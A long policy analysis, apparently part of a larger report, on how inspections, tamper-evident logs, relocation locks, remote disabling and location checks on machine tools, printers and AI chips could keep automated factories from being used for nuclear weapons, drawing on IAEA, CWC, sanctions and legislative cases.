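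Surprise visits reduce uncertainty about whether a factory is doing secret work. Suppose secret jobs take up 1% of machine time, and each check covers one random machine at a random moment. The chance of finding at least one such job in n checks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 39% for 50 checks and 95% for 300. With a day's notice, the owner can stop the secret work, and the chance falls to almost zero. Permanent sensors avoid this problem because they monitor every machine all the time, provided the owner cannot tamper with them.

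Inspectors also need a clear definition of a violation. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a registry of AI chips, supply-chain audits and reviews of computing logs, and point out that verification has no benchmark without such a definition. For factories, the simplest rule would follow the 1946 plan for atomic energy and make every unlogged job a violation, whatever its purpose.

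### Manufacturing declarations under the Additional Protocol

Many states already report some manufacturing to the IAEA. After the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had run a large secret programme, the agency's board approved a voluntary supplement to safeguards agreements. Article 2.a.(iv) of this supplement, the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), requires participating states to describe the scale of operations at each location that carries out any of the 15 activities listed in Annex I. These include assembling centrifuges, making heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite, and building hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling radioactive material by remote control.

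The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) says an entry should contain the firm's name and address, a short description of the work, and either the amount produced or the approximate capacity and how much of it the firm used. In one example, a fictional company can make about 200 centrifuges a year and made 20. States update their declarations every May for the previous calendar year. The agency then checks whether the manufacturing fits the state's declared nuclear programme and exports. A country that makes far more centrifuges than its known plants need should have to explain where the rest went.

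The agency's power to verify these entries is limited. Under Article 4, it "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" what states declare. If the workshop is outside a nuclear site, inspectors can ask for access only to resolve a question or an inconsistency. They normally have to let the state explain first and then give at least 24 hours' notice. A state that can't provide access must try to satisfy them by other means. Once inside, inspectors may look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation and read relevant production and shipping records. The samples can reveal tiny traces of uranium, but a workshop that only cuts metal doesn't leave any.

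These checks may expose a clumsy false entry, but they give little assurance that a state has left nothing out. Omissions matter because the IAEA, according to its advice to states, bases its verification work on their declarations.

The gap is larger for general-purpose factories. Under the IAEA guidelines, a state need not declare a general ability to make Annex I items if it is not making any, so it would not have to declare that a factory could start producing centrifuges within a week.

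Mayhew (2022), in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, recounts how Richard Hooper, an IAEA official, explained in 1997 why the negotiators kept the list narrow. Some items are necessary and sufficient signs of a process that produces nuclear material, while others are only weak evidence of one. Beryllium metal is weak evidence because other materials can do the same job. A general-purpose factory would be even weaker evidence, since almost everything it made would be unrelated to nuclear weapons.

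The IAEA's board could add factories to Annex I on the advice of an expert group, and the change would take effect four months later. But Mayhew reports that, as of 2022, the board had never amended the annex. A committee set up in 2005 considered an update, among many other proposals, but ended its two-year mandate without agreeing on any recommendations.

States with nuclear weapons also choose which parts of the protocol to accept. The text published by the UK government (2024) covers Annex I manufacturing only if it is linked to the fuel cycle of a state without nuclear weapons. If the first general-purpose factories are built in the United States and China, a regime that copied this exemption would not cover most of them.

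Iran offers the closest precedent for a continuous manufacturing record. Under the 2015 agreement, the IAEA used cameras and other measures to follow Iran's production of key centrifuge components. In February 2021 Iran began withholding the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras. Even with five years of good records, the agency could then no longer establish how many centrifuges Iran had made, because Iran might have made any number of components once the cameras were gone.

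### How inspectors check chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further than the Additional Protocol because it provides for routine inspections of private industry. Its members declare plants that make, process or use listed chemicals above certain amounts. They also declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals. The negotiators included these plants because some could switch to making weapons, which is also the reason to watch general-purpose factories.

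Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) give about five days' notice before visiting an ordinary plant and stay for up to 24 hours. They compare the equipment with the declared activity and look for signs of listed chemicals. In the years before the Covid pandemic, they carried out about 240 industry inspections a year, roughly 170 of them at ordinary plants. Members had declared more than 4,000 such plants, so the average plant could expect a visit about once every 25 years.

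No routine inspection is publicly known to have uncovered a weapons programme. This may be because the plants that inspectors visited had none, or because the visits were too rare and predictable to find one. The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member is known to have used this right. Syria joined in 2013 with an incomplete declaration, and inspectors were still asking about the gaps ten years later.

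Past production would be harder to detect in a factory than in a chemical plant. Chemicals leave residues in pipes and tanks that a laboratory can identify, but a milling machine that made a sensitive part last month looks just like one that made a pump housing, and its scrap may be the same metal. Factory inspections would therefore depend much more on the log. Visits every 25 years would be nearly useless if a factory could change products in a day.

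### What sensors and tamper-evident records can do

Researchers have tested ways to check a machine's work without relying on the machine's own report. Hoffman and Volpe describe a 2017 method for detecting sabotage, in which a computer compares the sound of a 3D printer with a recording of the same part being printed correctly. They do not give a success rate. The method needs a reference recording for every product, and a factory that makes thousands of new products would have few. Software might predict the right sound or power use from the logged instructions, but somebody would first have to show that this works across many kinds of machine.

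Without a reference recording, sound gives much less precise information. In 2016 a team led by Mohammad Al Faruque at the University of California, Irvine, recorded a plastic-filament printer and used machine learning to reconstruct its movements. The software identified the direction of movement about 78% of the time, and its estimates of length were off by about 18% on average. An inspector could use such a sensor to notice that a machine was working when it was logged as idle, but not to tell whether a part met a tolerance of a few micrometres. The team developed the method to show how a thief might steal a design, so inspectors' sensors would need protection from spies.

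The log also has to identify the exact file that a machine ran, because someone could alter a file without changing its name. In another experiment from 2016, which Hoffman and Volpe also describe, researchers tampered with the design file for a drone's propeller, and the drone fell from the sky. The log can identify a file by its digest, a short code computed from the whole file that changes if anyone alters even one character.

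Digests also make it hard to alter old records unnoticed. Each new entry includes the digest of the one before, so anyone who changes an old entry must also recompute every later digest. If the factory sends its latest digest to the inspectors every hour, the owner cannot replace last year's records without being detected. Hoffman and Volpe suggest a similar shared ledger for the output of a set of printers, with different levels of detail for different readers, but they warn that the technology is young and difficult to put into practice. Only sensors and physical checks can detect an entry that was false from the start or a job that nobody entered.

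Some methods let an owner prove compliance without revealing a design. The OPCW's analysis software can run in a restricted mode that compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and reports only the matches, so the company's other chemicals stay secret. In 2016, as part of research on nuclear disarmament, a Princeton team fired neutrons through arrangements of metal cubes, using detectors that already held the inverse of the expected image. If the object matched the reference, its image and the inverse cancelled out and the inspector saw only a uniform reading, but a pattern appeared if someone had swapped a cube.

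That experiment tested only whether one object was the same as another. A factory inspector would often need to know that a part was unlike any of many sensitive items, including some that nobody had yet designed. SecureDNA's encrypted comparison of genetic sequences is closer to what a factory needs, but it too works best when the dangerous designs are already known.

### Secrecy, surveillance and the volume of data

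Companies would object that a log contains their most valuable secrets. The Additional Protocol addresses a milder form of this objection by requiring the IAEA to protect commercial secrets under a strict confidentiality regime and by letting a state ask for "managed access", in which it limits what inspectors see as long as they can still answer their question. With a factory log, inspectors could work mainly from digests, weights and machine hours, and open a design only when these were inconsistent. But companies would have to accept a small loss of secrecy, because inspectors would also need to open some designs at random. Otherwise, an owner could make a sensitive part while keeping the totals consistent.

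The risk to customers is more serious. A government that could read the log would know who had ordered medical devices, printing equipment for an opposition newspaper or parts for a rival company's new product. Keeping customers' names under a separate key would help, as would publishing how often officials used it. Neither measure would restrain a government that controlled both keys. Governments in countries without independent courts would probably use the log for surveillance, so it should record as little about customers as possible. For example, it could leave out the buyers of any low-risk goods that are exempt from vetting.

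Storing the data is a minor problem. If each of 200 machines has ten sensor channels that take 1,000 four-byte readings a second, the factory produces about 690 gigabytes a day, or 250 terabytes a year. A year's data fits on about a dozen large hard disks. Interpreting the data is harder, because a machine may stop or use unusual amounts of power for many innocent reasons. As with the screening of orders, software would have to keep the number of false alarms low enough for people to investigate each one properly.

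### Factories that nobody has declared

A log covers only the factories that inspectors know about. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count four clear cases of secret nuclear work beyond basic research that were discovered after 1991: Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Better records at declared sites would not by themselves have revealed Syria's hidden reactor or Iran's undeclared enrichment plant.

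Inspectors could look for hidden factories by comparing sales of scarce components with the list of declared factories. If a maker had sold 500 high-end controllers in a country and inspectors could find only 450, they would know that 50 were missing. This works only while the components stay scarce and their makers cooperate. Satellite images, electricity use and deliveries of metal would give weaker clues, and an automated factory would have few workers who might report it.

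Declared factories still need logs, because otherwise a weapon programme could use them. With good logs, the programme would have to build a separate factory and keep it hidden, which takes time and creates more chances of discovery.

### A model of the race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog have built a mathematical model of whether nuclear weapons programmes will become easier to hide. It covers AI and manufacturing technology in general, not factory logs. They start with a score of 20 for states' ability to conceal a programme and 50 for the world's ability to detect one. Subtracting detection from concealment gives a starting balance of −30.

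Concealment grows smoothly because companies keep improving AI and manufacturing for commercial reasons. It follows an S-shaped curve, 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt)), where t is time in years, g is the growth rate and 120 is the ceiling. Detection improves in steps because governments have usually paid for big advances only after a crisis, as with the Additional Protocol, which followed the discovery of Iraq's programme. In the standard case, detection gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. In what Allison and Herzog call a "moonshot", governments invest early, and detection gains 12 points in year 1, 10 in year 3 and 10 in year 6.

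The chance of catching a secret programme is then 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × balance)). This gives 98% when detection leads by 10 points, 55% when the two are level and 12% when concealment leads by 10. The chance never falls below 10%. The moonshot also raises the 0.4 to 0.6, which makes the curve steeper.

Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 attempts a year, based on about ten technically capable states that each have a 0.5% chance of trying each year. In some runs, they also assume that states are opportunistic, so attempts become up to four times as frequent once concealment is far ahead of detection. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years.

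| Scenario | Initial doubling time of concealment | Standard detection | Moonshot | Standard, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

The 1.44 in the last row corresponds to a 76% chance of at least one undetected programme. The moonshot lowers that chance to 59%. Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection works well if AI advances slowly or moderately. If AI advances very fast, they expect more from controlling the technology itself and reducing states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

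The results depend mostly on when concealment overtakes detection. The detection curve is so steep that the model behaves almost like a switch. Without opportunism, the expected number is close to 0.045 for every year after the crossing. The standard crossing comes after 6.3 years with Limited AI and 1.1 years with Transformative AI. In the Transformative case, the moonshot delays the crossing by only about four months, so it hardly helps.

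This also makes the moonshot's best result look better than it is. With Limited AI, the expected number falls to almost zero because detection stays ahead for all ten years, but its lead shrinks to about 2 points by the tenth. In the same equations, concealment overtakes detection about four months later. Unless governments keep investing, the moonshot therefore delays the problem by roughly four years but does not solve it.

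Nobody has measured the starting scores, which strongly affect the results. If concealment started at 30 instead of 20, the crossing with Limited AI would come after about 4 years and the expected number would rise from 0.17 to about 0.27. That is as large a change as moving from Limited to Disruptive AI. The shapes of the curves are also open to dispute. Commercial satellites and AI image analysis may improve detection smoothly too, while states with weak institutions have often struggled to use new technology in their nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog call the model a heuristic and do not present its results as forecasts. It supports the conclusion that early upgrades are worth much more than late ones if concealment grows smoothly and detection improves only after crises, but it cannot show how likely an undetected programme is.

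The main effect of factory logs would probably be to raise the 10% minimum, the chance of discovery that remains even when concealment is far ahead of detection. Allison and Herzog write that raising this minimum to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their formula gives a reduction of only about 6%, because the share of programmes that escape falls from 90% to 85%. If logs and surprise visits raised the minimum to 50%, the expected number with Transformative AI and no opportunism would fall from 0.40 to about 0.22. This assumes that every programme uses a declared factory; a programme with its own hidden factory would still face a minimum of 10%.

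## Building limits into the machines

A log can reveal a forbidden job only after a machine has done it. A hardware-enabled control, which is built into equipment to restrict who can use it, where and for what, may prevent the job. Before starting, a machine can check whether its licence is current, where it is, who is using it and what it is about to make. The table ranks these checks by how reliably a machine can carry them out.

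| Check | How the machine does it | Reliability | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Compares today's date with the expiry date in a code from the maker | High | Whether the maker should have granted the licence |
| Location | Senses movement, reads a satellite position or answers a timed signal | Fairly high | What people do with the machine at that address |
| User | Asks for a password, card or fingerprint | Medium | Whom the user works for |
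| Product | Compares the design with forbidden designs | Low | What an ordinary-looking part is for |

Limits on when a machine can run are probably the easiest to enforce, followed by limits on where it runs, who uses it and what it makes. The maker can digitally sign a licence that has an expiry date, which means adding a number that only the maker can compute but any of its machines can verify. The machine then only has to compare the expiry date with the current date. Sensors can measure a machine's location. A fingerprint identifies a person but not that person's employer, and in an automated factory the user may be another computer program. To judge a product, the machine would have to infer its purpose from its shape, and many shapes serve several purposes.

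The most reliable checks work against theft and resale, but not against a dishonest customer who uses the machine at its approved location. SCOPE, the Malaysian company that made centrifuge parts for Khan's network, did the work in its own factory with its own staff, so the job would have passed checks on licence, location and user.

### Relocation detection on Japanese machine tools

Japanese builders have put a location check on ordinary industrial machines. The check supplements a written assurance, signed by buyers of many Japanese machine tools, that they will use the machine only for civil purposes and will not resell or export it without consent. Some of these assurances go to Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which licenses the exports. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA) explains the rules to owners in *Manage machine tools made in Japan with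 precaution* (2024).

Relocation detection helps enforce the promise. If someone moves a machine tool, a device stops it from running until the maker releases it. The details differ between makers, but it works roughly as follows.

1. Installation. The German-Japanese builder DMG MORI locks a machine until it reaches the customer. According to DMG MORI's *Export Control*, its export-control staff first register the satellite position of the intended site and the name of the employee who will go there. That employee takes a second reading on site, and the machine starts only if the two match.
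2. Trigger. Sensors detect that someone has moved the machine. A warning plate that JMTBA reproduces says that strong vibration can also set off the device.
3. Lockout. The machine will not restart.
4. Consent. The owner should have asked the supplier before the move. JMTBA's *Respond to end-users of machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024) tells local dealers to pass such requests to the Japanese exporter, with details of the new user and purpose, and to wait for its decision. In some cases METI must also agree.
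5. Release. The maker issues a new code. At Yamazaki Mazak, another large builder, the code changes with every move, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*, so an owner cannot reuse an old one.

Mazak and DMG MORI both say that they fit the device to every machine, including models that need no export licence. They therefore do not have to predict which models a weapon programme might want. But this policy also carries a commercial risk. The president of Mazak's US company admitted that some customers might be reluctant to buy, and those customers could turn to a builder that does not fit the device.

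METI allows an owner to relocate a machine if the exporter has dealt with the risk of diversion and, where necessary, reported to the ministry in advance, according to *METI FAQ update in post license* (2011), a post by a Japanese export-control specialist. The post also mentions foreign colleagues who complained that a ministry in Tokyo was in effect regulating factories outside Japan.

Owners have reasons to comply even without the lock. The assurance lasts until the owner scraps the machine, and JMTBA (2024) warns that anyone who breaks it may lose service on other machines that were not involved in the violation. The association also asks dealers who visit a factory for other reasons to notice whether the machine is still there, whether anyone has altered it, and whether another company in the building does military work. These visits help establish who is using the machine and what they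 are making, which the lock cannot detect.

### Whether the locks kept machines out of arms plants

Russia's arms industry offers the best test. Western countries and Japan tightened their bans on machine-tool sales to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Ukraine publishes lists of the foreign machines it identifies in Russian plants. In April 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence service added 66 items from German, Japanese, Taiwanese, Swiss and other builders, according to Інше ТВ's *ГУР розширює перелік іноземного обладнання у російському ВПК* (2026). The service asked for mandatory GPS trackers that a machine would need in order to run, presumably because many of the machines it had found had no trackers.

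The largest known diversion involved lathes from the Japanese builder Tsugami. A METI investigation found that more than 300 had gone missing after being sold to seven Chinese companies, and that about 30 were in Russia, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms*. Nobody could disable the lathes remotely, so Japan told Tsugami to stop supporting them and to stop doing business with the companies involved.

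Those 300 may be a small part of the trade. Russian imports of Tsugami machines and parts rose from $2.5 million in 2021 to $62 million in 2024, according to customs records that The Insider examined. Only 4 of the 206 shipments in 2024 contained goods marked as used, so the trade consisted mostly of new machines that dealers had diverted. A lock helps against this only if it is active when the machine leaves the factory, as at DMG MORI.

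Tsugami also builds lathes in China. Reporters from StateWatch, a Ukrainian research group, posed as Russian buyers for *“Lost” Machines* (2025). A Chinese trader told them it could not supply Japanese-made lathes but offered any model from Tsugami's Chinese subsidiary. A regime that covers only exports from Japan would miss these lathes. DMG MORI says it has recently begun to apply its Japanese checks to machines from its plants in the United States, Europe, China and India too.

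It is unclear from these accounts whether the diverted lathes had relocation detectors, so the Tsugami case shows that dealer checks failed but may not be evidence about the locks. Many other machines in Russian arms plants arrived before the bans. The Kyiv Independent's *Investigation* names more than 50 Russian defence companies with German, Swiss or Swedish machines, many of which they bought before 2022. Russian firms also buy second-hand machines through China. Business Insider reports that an analyst at C4ADS, a Washington research group, told the Financial Times that a machining centre two or three decades old can still make simple weapon components.

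Such long lives delay the effect of any built-in limit. If machines last 25 years and the total number stays constant, owners replace 4% a year. Five years after a law required locks on all new machines, only about 20% of the machines in use would have one. For the other 80%, a regime would have to rely on withholding parts and service, which works slowly and can be evaded. Galika-Service, the Russian company in the Kyiv Independent's investigation, found Western parts for its customers' machines despite sanctions. It had contracts worth nearly 3 million dollars in total with 87 customers, 51 of them in the defence sector.

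A lock may also be built into the wrong component. Chinese builders buy control systems from FANUC and Siemens and install them in their own machines, some of which reach Russian arms plants. ZN.UA's *Machine Tools for Iskanders* describes one Russian distributor's 2025 catalogue, in which almost every machine had a controller from one of the two firms. FANUC told the Ukrainian newspaper that it requires customers to promise in writing not to supply Russia. Siemens said that goods can reach Russia without a manufacturer's knowledge. If FANUC and Siemens built the lock into their controllers, every machine that used one would have the lock, whoever made the machine.

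The case for building limits into the machines extends to nuclear controls. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Information on Shenyang Machine Tool Company’s Illicit Sales* describes a Chinese builder's sales to North Korea. The company used imported Western control units for six-axis machines, which are on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. But the West's advantage in control units may not last. According to UNN's *From China to Germany*, Ukrainian intelligence finds a growing number of Chinese machines in Russian missile plants, including a five-axis machining centre at the plant that builds Iskander missiles. The Chinese machines still depend on foreign controllers, spindles and bearings. Russia is developing its own controllers, although several customers of one distributor said they preferred FANUC's.

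Locks on the machines also do not protect the factory that builds them. DMG MORI says it stopped production at its plant in Ulyanovsk, Russia, and mothballed it to keep the technology from the Russian government. VSquare reports that Russian journalists found machines assembled there on sale long after sanctions began, and that the state took over the plant in February 2024. According to ZN.UA, the plant exhibited copies of two Western models with a Russian control system in May 2026. An owner of automated factories who relied on sealed machines would face the same problem if a government seized the factory that made them.

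Nuclear weapon laboratories have bought such machines too. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei analysed more than 900 tender and contract documents that China's main nuclear weapons laboratory had published since 2022, and found many Western machine tools. The Western companies' own sales appeared to be legal, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Western machine tools evade sanctions to fuel China’s nuclear program*. Table.Media's *German machines in China’s nuclear program* (2023) lists DMG MORI among the makers whose products may have reached the laboratory. There is no public information on whether those machines had the company's satellite lock. China tested its first bomb in 1964, so these purchases helped an existing arsenal rather than spreading nuclear weapons to a new state.

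All this evidence has the same bias, because investigators find the machines that got through and never see the sales that locks prevented. A fair test would compare machines with and without locks. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that builders had sold 4,000 machines with locks and 6,000 similar ones without, and that investigators found 10 of the locked machines and 90 of the others in arms plants. The diversion rates would be 0.25% and 1.5%, which would suggest that locks cut diversion to about a sixth, unless the two groups of buyers differed in other ways. Makers know which serial numbers have locks, and Ukraine collects data on machines in Russia. METI could ask the makers and Ukraine for their records and publish the result.

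### Switching machines off from a distance

A relocation detector acts by itself, but remote disabling requires somebody to decide to stop a particular machine and send it a command. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that some of it travelled more than 1,000 kilometres to Chechnya, where the thieves discovered that it had been locked remotely. They could still sell the parts, and CNN's source thought they were looking for a way around the lock.

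The Dutch company ASML can do the same with much more valuable equipment. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable its most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded. It has not had to do so. ASML is unusually well placed to disable these machines because it has only a handful of customers for them, knows where each machine is, and has engineers who service them continually. A manufacturer that sells lathes through dealers has none of these advantages.

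A command to stop also has to reach the machine, so it is a weak control on one without a connection. With an expiring licence, the machine stops unless the maker keeps renewing its permission. The designer has to choose how long each licence lasts. Call this period T, and suppose that the machine normally renews its licence when r days remain.

- If the maker's renewal service breaks down, no machine stops for the first r days.
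- If somebody diverts a machine and the maker refuses to renew, it runs for between r and T more days.
- If the diversion happens at a random moment, it runs for (T + r) ÷ 2 more days on average.

With 60-day licences renewed when 30 days remain, customers can keep working through a month-long breakdown of the renewal service, but a diverted machine runs for another 45 days on average. With 14-day licences renewed when 7 days remain, a diverted machine runs for only about 10 days on average, but a breakdown of more than a week begins to stop innocent factories. The designer cannot avoid this trade-off, because the time left at renewal both protects customers during a breakdown and sets the shortest time a diverted machine keeps working. Machines that could do serious harm within days would need very short licences and an extremely reliable renewal service.

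### Location checks for AI chips

Smugglers have moved large numbers of restricted AI chips to China, often through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The chips usually sit in connected data centres, which allows a location check that would not suit an offline lathe. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes this check, in which a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay.

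The delay before a chip replies limits how far away it can be. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replies after t milliseconds is within 100 × t kilometres. Suppose a chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a server in Singapore. If it replies within 10 milliseconds, it is less than 1,000 kilometres from the server and cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away and would require at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip has been moved, since ordinary congestion also causes delays. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is in the permitted region, but it cannot locate a missing one.

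Signal delay is too coarse a measure to identify the building a controller is in, because each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres of uncertainty. It could show that the controller was in the right country, but inspectors would still need satellite positioning or visits to know that it was in a declared factory.

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would legally require checks on chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* repeats a congressional committee's statement that the Commerce Department would have to require location verification. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill does not force companies to adopt location tracking or remote shutdown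 and lets their existing security practices count. Much would therefore depend on how the department wrote the rules.

By November the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December the last committee chairman whose consent it needed agreed to put it in the final version with minimal changes (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Both houses still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century. The technology is already available. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from such delays.

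### Printers that check for gun parts

Two US states have tried to make 3D printers check what they are about to print and block guns. According to the Los Angeles Times article *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns*, American police recovered about 1,600 privately made guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, although the federal figures do not show how many were 3D-printed.

New York's governor signed the first such law on 27 May 2026. A 3D printer would have to check every file with software that looks for firearms and illegal firearm parts, and print only if the software found none. Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* covers machines that cut material away as well as printers that add it, so it could apply to a computer-controlled milling machine. A working group has a year to recommend standards. If it finds that the technology is not feasible, the state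 does not have to write any rules until the group finds that it is.

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2047 on 26 September. It leaves the technical standard to ASTM International, a private body that publishes industrial standards but has none on this subject. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), the state's justice department must check every three months, starting no later than July 2027, whether ASTM has published one. If ASTM has published a standard and the department finds that the technology can work, the department has two years to issue guidance or rules, and a ban on selling printers without the technology starts a year after that. If no standard exists by 1 July 2029, the department may stop checking.

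| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Printers and computer-controlled cutting machines | Printers that build objects in layers |
| Who decides whether it is feasible | A working group appointed by the state | The justice department, after ASTM has published a standard |
| Earliest likely start | 2029 | About 2030 if the state takes all the time it has |
| What could stop it | A finding that it is not feasible | No ASTM standard by July 2029 |
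| Printers that people already own | Exempt | Exempt |

Earlier drafts of California's bill set fixed dates, required manufacturers to certify each model and made it a crime to disable the check in order to make guns. Legislators removed these provisions. But they also dropped an exemption for industrial printers, according to Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*, so the ban could eventually reach some factories. Printers used only to make film props remain exempt.

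Critics mostly doubt that the software can tell a gun part from a harmless object, since tubes, brackets and levers are common shapes. TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group: "there is no world where the mandated technology actually works as intended". Stricter software would block more harmless objects. If it sent files to a remote server, the server's owner could see people's private designs and companies' trade secrets.

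Open firmware is a separate problem. Firmware is the software that controls a machine's hardware, and many printers run versions that anyone may inspect and change. A check offers little security if users can edit it. *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns* reports critics' objection that requiring a check users cannot edit would exclude much of the open-source software on which the industry relies. EFF adds that established manufacturers could use the rules to lock customers into their products and shut out new competitors.

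Supporters reply that an imperfect check can still be useful. Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, calls the rules an extra barrier. An employee of Physna, which sells software for comparing shapes, told the Associated Press that the method is mature and ready for this task, though his company would presumably profit from the laws. The feasibility clauses also address part of the criticism, since neither state can impose a check that its own experts have found unworkable. The head of the Association of 3D Printing supports both laws but expects them to fail, because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere.

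Even a small error rate would affect many people. The association estimates that there are more than 3 million printers worldwide. If each did 100 jobs a year, software that wrongly blocked one job in a thousand would stop 300,000 a year. A factory that screens orders can pass a doubtful one to a specialist, but nobody is available to review a job blocked by a home printer. A check on an automated factory should therefore pause any doubtful job and refer it to a human reviewer.

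### Why banknotes are easier to recognise

Photocopiers have done something similar for decades. Many banknotes carry a fixed pattern of small rings, known as the EURion constellation, and many colour copiers will not copy a page if they detect it. Central banks also supply the makers of image-editing programs with software that recognises banknotes, and several makers have adopted it voluntarily.

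This works because central banks design the notes that copiers have to recognise. They can put the same mark on every note and choose one that hardly ever appears on anything else, so false alarms are rare. A counterfeiter has to reproduce the mark, since a copy without it would look wrong. The copier only has to find a few rings at the right distances from each other.

Gun parts carry no standard mark that software could look for. The law defines them by what they do, and many different shapes can do the same thing. People who design illegal parts have good reason to make them look unlike known ones, and some innocent parts will resemble gun parts by accident. Software therefore has to set a cutoff within a continuous range of shapes, and changing the cutoff to catch more gun parts also blocks more pipes and brackets.

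Parts for nuclear equipment would be even harder to recognise than gun parts. Whether they are suitable often depends on the material, the heat treatment and a tolerance of a few micrometres, which a shape-matching program may ignore. New York's law lets the state build a library of gun designs and give manufacturers access to it. A library of centrifuge designs would be far too dangerous to share this way, so machines would need an encrypted comparison like SecureDNA's.

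Banknote recognition has limits too. By 2014, ordinary inkjet and laser printers accounted for more than half of the counterfeit money recovered in the United States, according to the Secret Service. The check probably stops people from copying notes on impulse, but a state weapon programme has more patience and better engineers than almost any counterfeiter.

A more promising approach is to limit what a machine can do. Siemens, for example, has sold an export version of one of its controllers that coordinates no more than four axes at once, because many export controls begin at five. Enforcing such a limit does not require working out what a part is for. Under a control regime, manufacturers could ship every machine in a restricted mode and unlock higher precision or more axes only for customers who had passed vetting. The restriction would be only as strong as the protection around the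 software that imposed it, and it would not stop anyone from making parts that a four-axis machine can produce.

### The costs of an off-switch

Anyone who takes over the maker's system could use it to stop its customers' machines. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers entered the network used to manage modems for a satellite internet service owned by the US company Viasat. They used it to send commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe, and about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost their remote monitoring. If most of a country's factories depended on one maker's release codes, a similar attack could halt much of its economy.

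Accidental lockouts are less serious if they happen independently. Suppose a factory has 200 machines, each locks by mistake once in a hundred years, and the maker needs three days to release it. The factory loses 200 × 0.01 × 3 = 6 machine-days a year, out of about 73,000. If an earthquake set off all 200 detectors at once, the factory would lose 600 machine-days, just when people nearby might urgently need its products. JMTBA tells owners to consult the supplier if they have to move a machine because of a disaster, which works only if the supplier can answer.

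Limiting how many machines a maker can lock at once would reduce the danger. If the system could lock at most 1% of a maker's machines a day, an attacker would need more than three months to lock them all, which would give the maker time to respond. Ordinary enforcement would rarely require anything faster. Locking a machine could also require two keys, one held by the maker and one by an independent official, the same arrangement as for the readable copy of a usage log.

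Makers can also abuse these locks. In 2023, security specialists in Poland reported that software in trains made by Newag stopped the trains from running after a stay at certain rival workshops, which it identified by satellite position. Newag denied having programmed this and sued the specialists. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission and two states sued John Deere, alleging that it forced farmers to use its dealers by withholding its full repair software from them and from independent mechanics. A regime that legally required locks would give every maker a similar opportunity, so it should also require makers to unlock a machine for any repair that does not affect the controlled functions.

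Foreign governments will worry about this power even if nobody has abused it. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether chips it sold in China could be tracked or shut down remotely. The company replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches. Buyers who fear a kill switch have a reason to develop equipment without one, so a strict lock could shorten the time during which foreign controllers are scarce enough to restrict.

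Customers might tolerate the lock if a refused release, like a refused order, came with published reasons and a quick independent appeal. A third party would need to hold a copy of the release system in case the maker went bankrupt or its government cut off a customer for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. Even then, the lock would work only while customers had to buy machines from makers that fitted it, because a factory that could build its own machine tools could leave it out.

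## Controlling factories that can build more factories

Licences, logs and locks all depend on a supplier to install or check them. The owner of a factory that can build another factory may not need that supplier, and can leave the locks and logs out of the copy. The danger depends on how much of itself a factory can make and how fast.

### Closure

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to study seriously whether a machine could build a copy of itself. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes the machine he imagined. It sits in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a tape. It picks up a part, throws it back if it is the wrong one, and joins the right parts together until it has built a second body. Then the first machine copies its tape onto the new one and switches it on.

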